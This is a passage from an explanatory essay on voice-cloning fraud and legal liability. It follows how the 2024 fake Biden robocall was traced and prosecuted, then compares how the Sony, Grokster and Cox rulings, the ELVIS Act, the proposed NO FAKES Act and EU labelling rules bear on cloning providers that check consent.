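An unnamed source told Murphy and colleagues that by January 27 ElevenLabs had traced the clip to a user and suspended the account. The company required a credit card for cloning, so it probably had a name to give investigators, but it is unclear whether it gave them one. The name would have been the magician's or, if he used someone else's card, the cardholder's. Kramer said the magician had not known what the clip was for, so the account alone might not have led investigators to the person who planned the calls.

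Phone records helped trace the calls to the people behind them. An industry group that traces illegal calls found that Lingo Telecom was the first carrier to handle many of them. Lingo pointed to Life Corp., which identified Voice Broadcasting and its client, Kramer. Kramer had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls, but Life's answer to the FCC's subpoena is dated February 7, 17 days after they were made. Axios' *Fake Biden robocall traced to companies in Texas, New Hampshire AG says* (2024) quotes Lingo as saying it suspended the account the day state investigators contacted it. The magician went public on February 23, and Kramer admitted his role three days later.

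Kramer was harder to punish than to find. The FCC fined him $6 million for displaying a false phone number with intent to defraud and cause harm. It charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total. He would have faced the same fine if he had hired a human impressionist, but not if he had used his own number.

New Hampshire also charged him with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 counts in June 2025. Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not approved it (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers added that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate there. Kramer testified that he had meant the calls as a warning about AI.

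The League of Women Voters brought a civil case against Kramer, and he never appeared in court for it. Five months after the acquittal, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and banned him from doing the same thing nationwide. Kramer said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

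Tracing identified the culprit in under three weeks, but that was 15 days after the election. Kramer was also unusually easy to find because he used his own email, an American calling company and a helper who talked to the press. An overseas gang would probably leave investigators far fewer leads.

A check before cloning would have worked better here. Biden would not have read out a consent statement for Kramer, and a blocklist of famous voices could have flagged his. At the time, ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians' voices for obvious parody, but this one did not qualify.

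### Copyright law and tools with some lawful uses

If the person who misused the tool can't or won't pay, a victim may try to sue the company that supplied it. American courts have developed the rules for such lawsuits mostly in copyright cases. Copyright protects recordings but not the voice itself, so these rules apply to voice cloning mainly by analogy.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers copied television programmes. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony because the recorder was capable of "substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that file-sharing companies could be liable for their users' piracy if they had promoted their software for that purpose.

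The Court restated both rules on March 25, 2026, in a case record companies brought against the internet provider Cox over its subscribers' piracy. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), the majority held that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. The majority wrote that "mere knowledge that a service will be used to infringe is insufficient", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but argued for keeping other grounds for liability.

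Suppose 2% of one cloning service's users are patients and 98% are misusers, while another service has 60% creators and 40% misusers. Under the *Sony* rule, the service for creators is safe. It is less certain that the service for patients is, because the Court has never said how small a lawful share can be and still count as substantial. In *Grokster*, roughly 90% of the files appeared to be infringing. Three justices thought the remaining 10% was enough to protect the companies, and three thought the evidence was too weak. The Court avoided the question by deciding the case on inducement.

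A 2% share is even smaller. But the *Sony* rule considers what a product can do as well as what its current customers do with it. The provider could argue that the same software would serve any narrator who signed up. I expect that argument to succeed more often than not, though a judge who saw 980 frauds for every 20 patients might look hard for a reason to reject it.

Inducement doesn't depend on these shares. The service with 2% patients would be safe if it advertised only to people losing their speech, while the one with 60% creators could be liable if its advertisements showed how to fake a call from someone's boss.

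Since the Cox decision, providers have faced less legal risk for failing to act on copyright infringement. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* concludes that a company is no longer liable just because it knew about infringement and failed to enforce the rules more strongly.

### Laws written for voices

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice directly. It also makes a company liable for supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. The service with 60% creators would probably be safe. The other service would be at serious risk if a court judged its function by who most of its customers were, but safer if the court looked at what the company designed it to do.

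Judging a service's primary function by counting customers could penalise one that does more good than harm. In the worked example, the service with the better gate admits 18 patients and 49 misusers. It is well worth running, but by that count its primary function would still be unauthorised cloning.

The proposed federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone, not just celebrities, a right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would make a company liable for a product in any of three situations:

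- the company primarily designed it to make unauthorised replicas of "a specifically identified individual or individuals"
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from making them
- the company markets it for making them

In most cases the company is liable only if it also knows, or deliberately avoids knowing, that the product fits one of these descriptions. If it fits none of them, the company is not liable for what users make with it.

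The phrase about specifically identified individuals greatly narrows the bill. The bill would cover an app sold as a generator of one singer's voice, but it might not cover either hypothetical service, because a general service that copies whatever voice a customer uploads isn't aimed at a particular person. Without that phrase, the service with 2% patients would be at serious risk of liability, especially if it served those patients free, because a court might not consider free use commercially significant.

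| Rule | 2% patients, 98% misusers | 60% creators, 40% misusers |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial noninfringing uses (*Sony*) | Uncertain, but with a good defence | Protected |
| Inducement (*Grokster*) | Depends on how the company promotes it | Depends on how the company promotes it |
| Primary purpose or function (ELVIS Act) | Serious risk | Probably safe |
| NO FAKES Act | Probably safe unless aimed at particular people | Probably safe unless aimed at particular people |

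The bill would be tougher on people who use clones, but mainly when they make the clones public. A scam call to one person may not count as public, so prosecutors would still rely on fraud law. A separate proposal, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would fill part of that gap with up to three years in prison for using a digital impersonation to defraud someone. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* (2026) notes that the act also covers imaginary people presented as real, which would include a designed voice posing as a bank's security department. The act would also have a federal working group publish methods for detecting and tracing such fraud.

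The NO FAKES Act would also settle who can consent to cloning a dead person's voice. That right would pass to the person's heirs for ten years, or longer if the heirs kept using the voice publicly. The son with three voicemails could then have a clone of his father's voice read a bedtime story, if he had inherited the right and could prove it to a provider.

As introduced in May 2026, the bill would also have let someone whose voice appeared in an unauthorised clip get a subpoena from a court clerk, ordering an online service to identify whoever was responsible.

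The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). On September 30, Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

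### Voice actors' lawsuits and European labels

Voice actors have had some success under older state laws. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo in 2024, alleging that it had sold clones of their voices under invented names. They had recorded voice samples for clients they found online, who said the recordings were for research or internal tests. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let them pursue claims under the state's laws on contracts, consumer protection and the commercial use of a person's voice.

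The actors accused Lovo of making and selling the clones itself, so the rules about tools that customers misuse mattered much less. A recorded consent statement could also have made a difference, because neither actor could have read aloud a sentence about creating a synthetic voice and still believed that the recording was for research.

The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies whose systems generate synthetic audio to mark it in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement took effect in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. A business that publishes a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

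This should make tracing easier when a clip comes from a company that complies. But a provider has to mark a patient's authorised clone and a fraudster's unauthorised one the same way, and the mark doesn't show who consented.

### Whether the law rewards checking consent

Very little of this law directly rewards a provider for checking consent. Under the *Sony* rule, a service with enough lawful uses is protected whether it checks or not. Checking would help a company accused of inducement, because it is evidence that the company did not want unauthorised clones. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* explains that Cox benefited in this way from having warned subscribers and closed accounts. But having users tick a box and closing a few accounts might protect a cloning company nearly as well as requiring a live reading, at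 much less cost.

The ELVIS Act gives services a stronger reason to check consent. A working check reduces the share of unauthorised clones, which makes it harder to argue that producing them is the product's primary function. This matters most to a service that many people misuse, and hardly at all to one where legitimate creators are already a clear majority of users.

Under the NO FAKES Act, a general cloning service could qualify for protection with no consent check. The sponsors avoided punishing companies for being careful, since using a tool to remove content would not by itself count as knowing about a violation. But passing a provider's check would not give a customer the legal right to use an actor's voice. The actor would have to sign a written licence that lasts no more than ten years and describes the intended uses in reasonably specific terms. OpenAI's and Microsoft's spoken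 consent statements don't set a time limit or describe the intended uses. A patient cloning her own voice would need no licence, because she already holds the right to it.

In Illinois, checking consent may increase a provider's legal risk, because software that compares voices can create a voiceprint. European providers must label their audio whether or not they check consent.

Phone carriers face more pressure to know their customers than cloning companies do. After the Biden calls, Lingo, the company that carried them, paid $1 million to settle with the FCC and agreed to check its customers' identities more thoroughly. The FCC regulates carriers, so the settlement put no such duty on ElevenLabs, whose software had made the voice.
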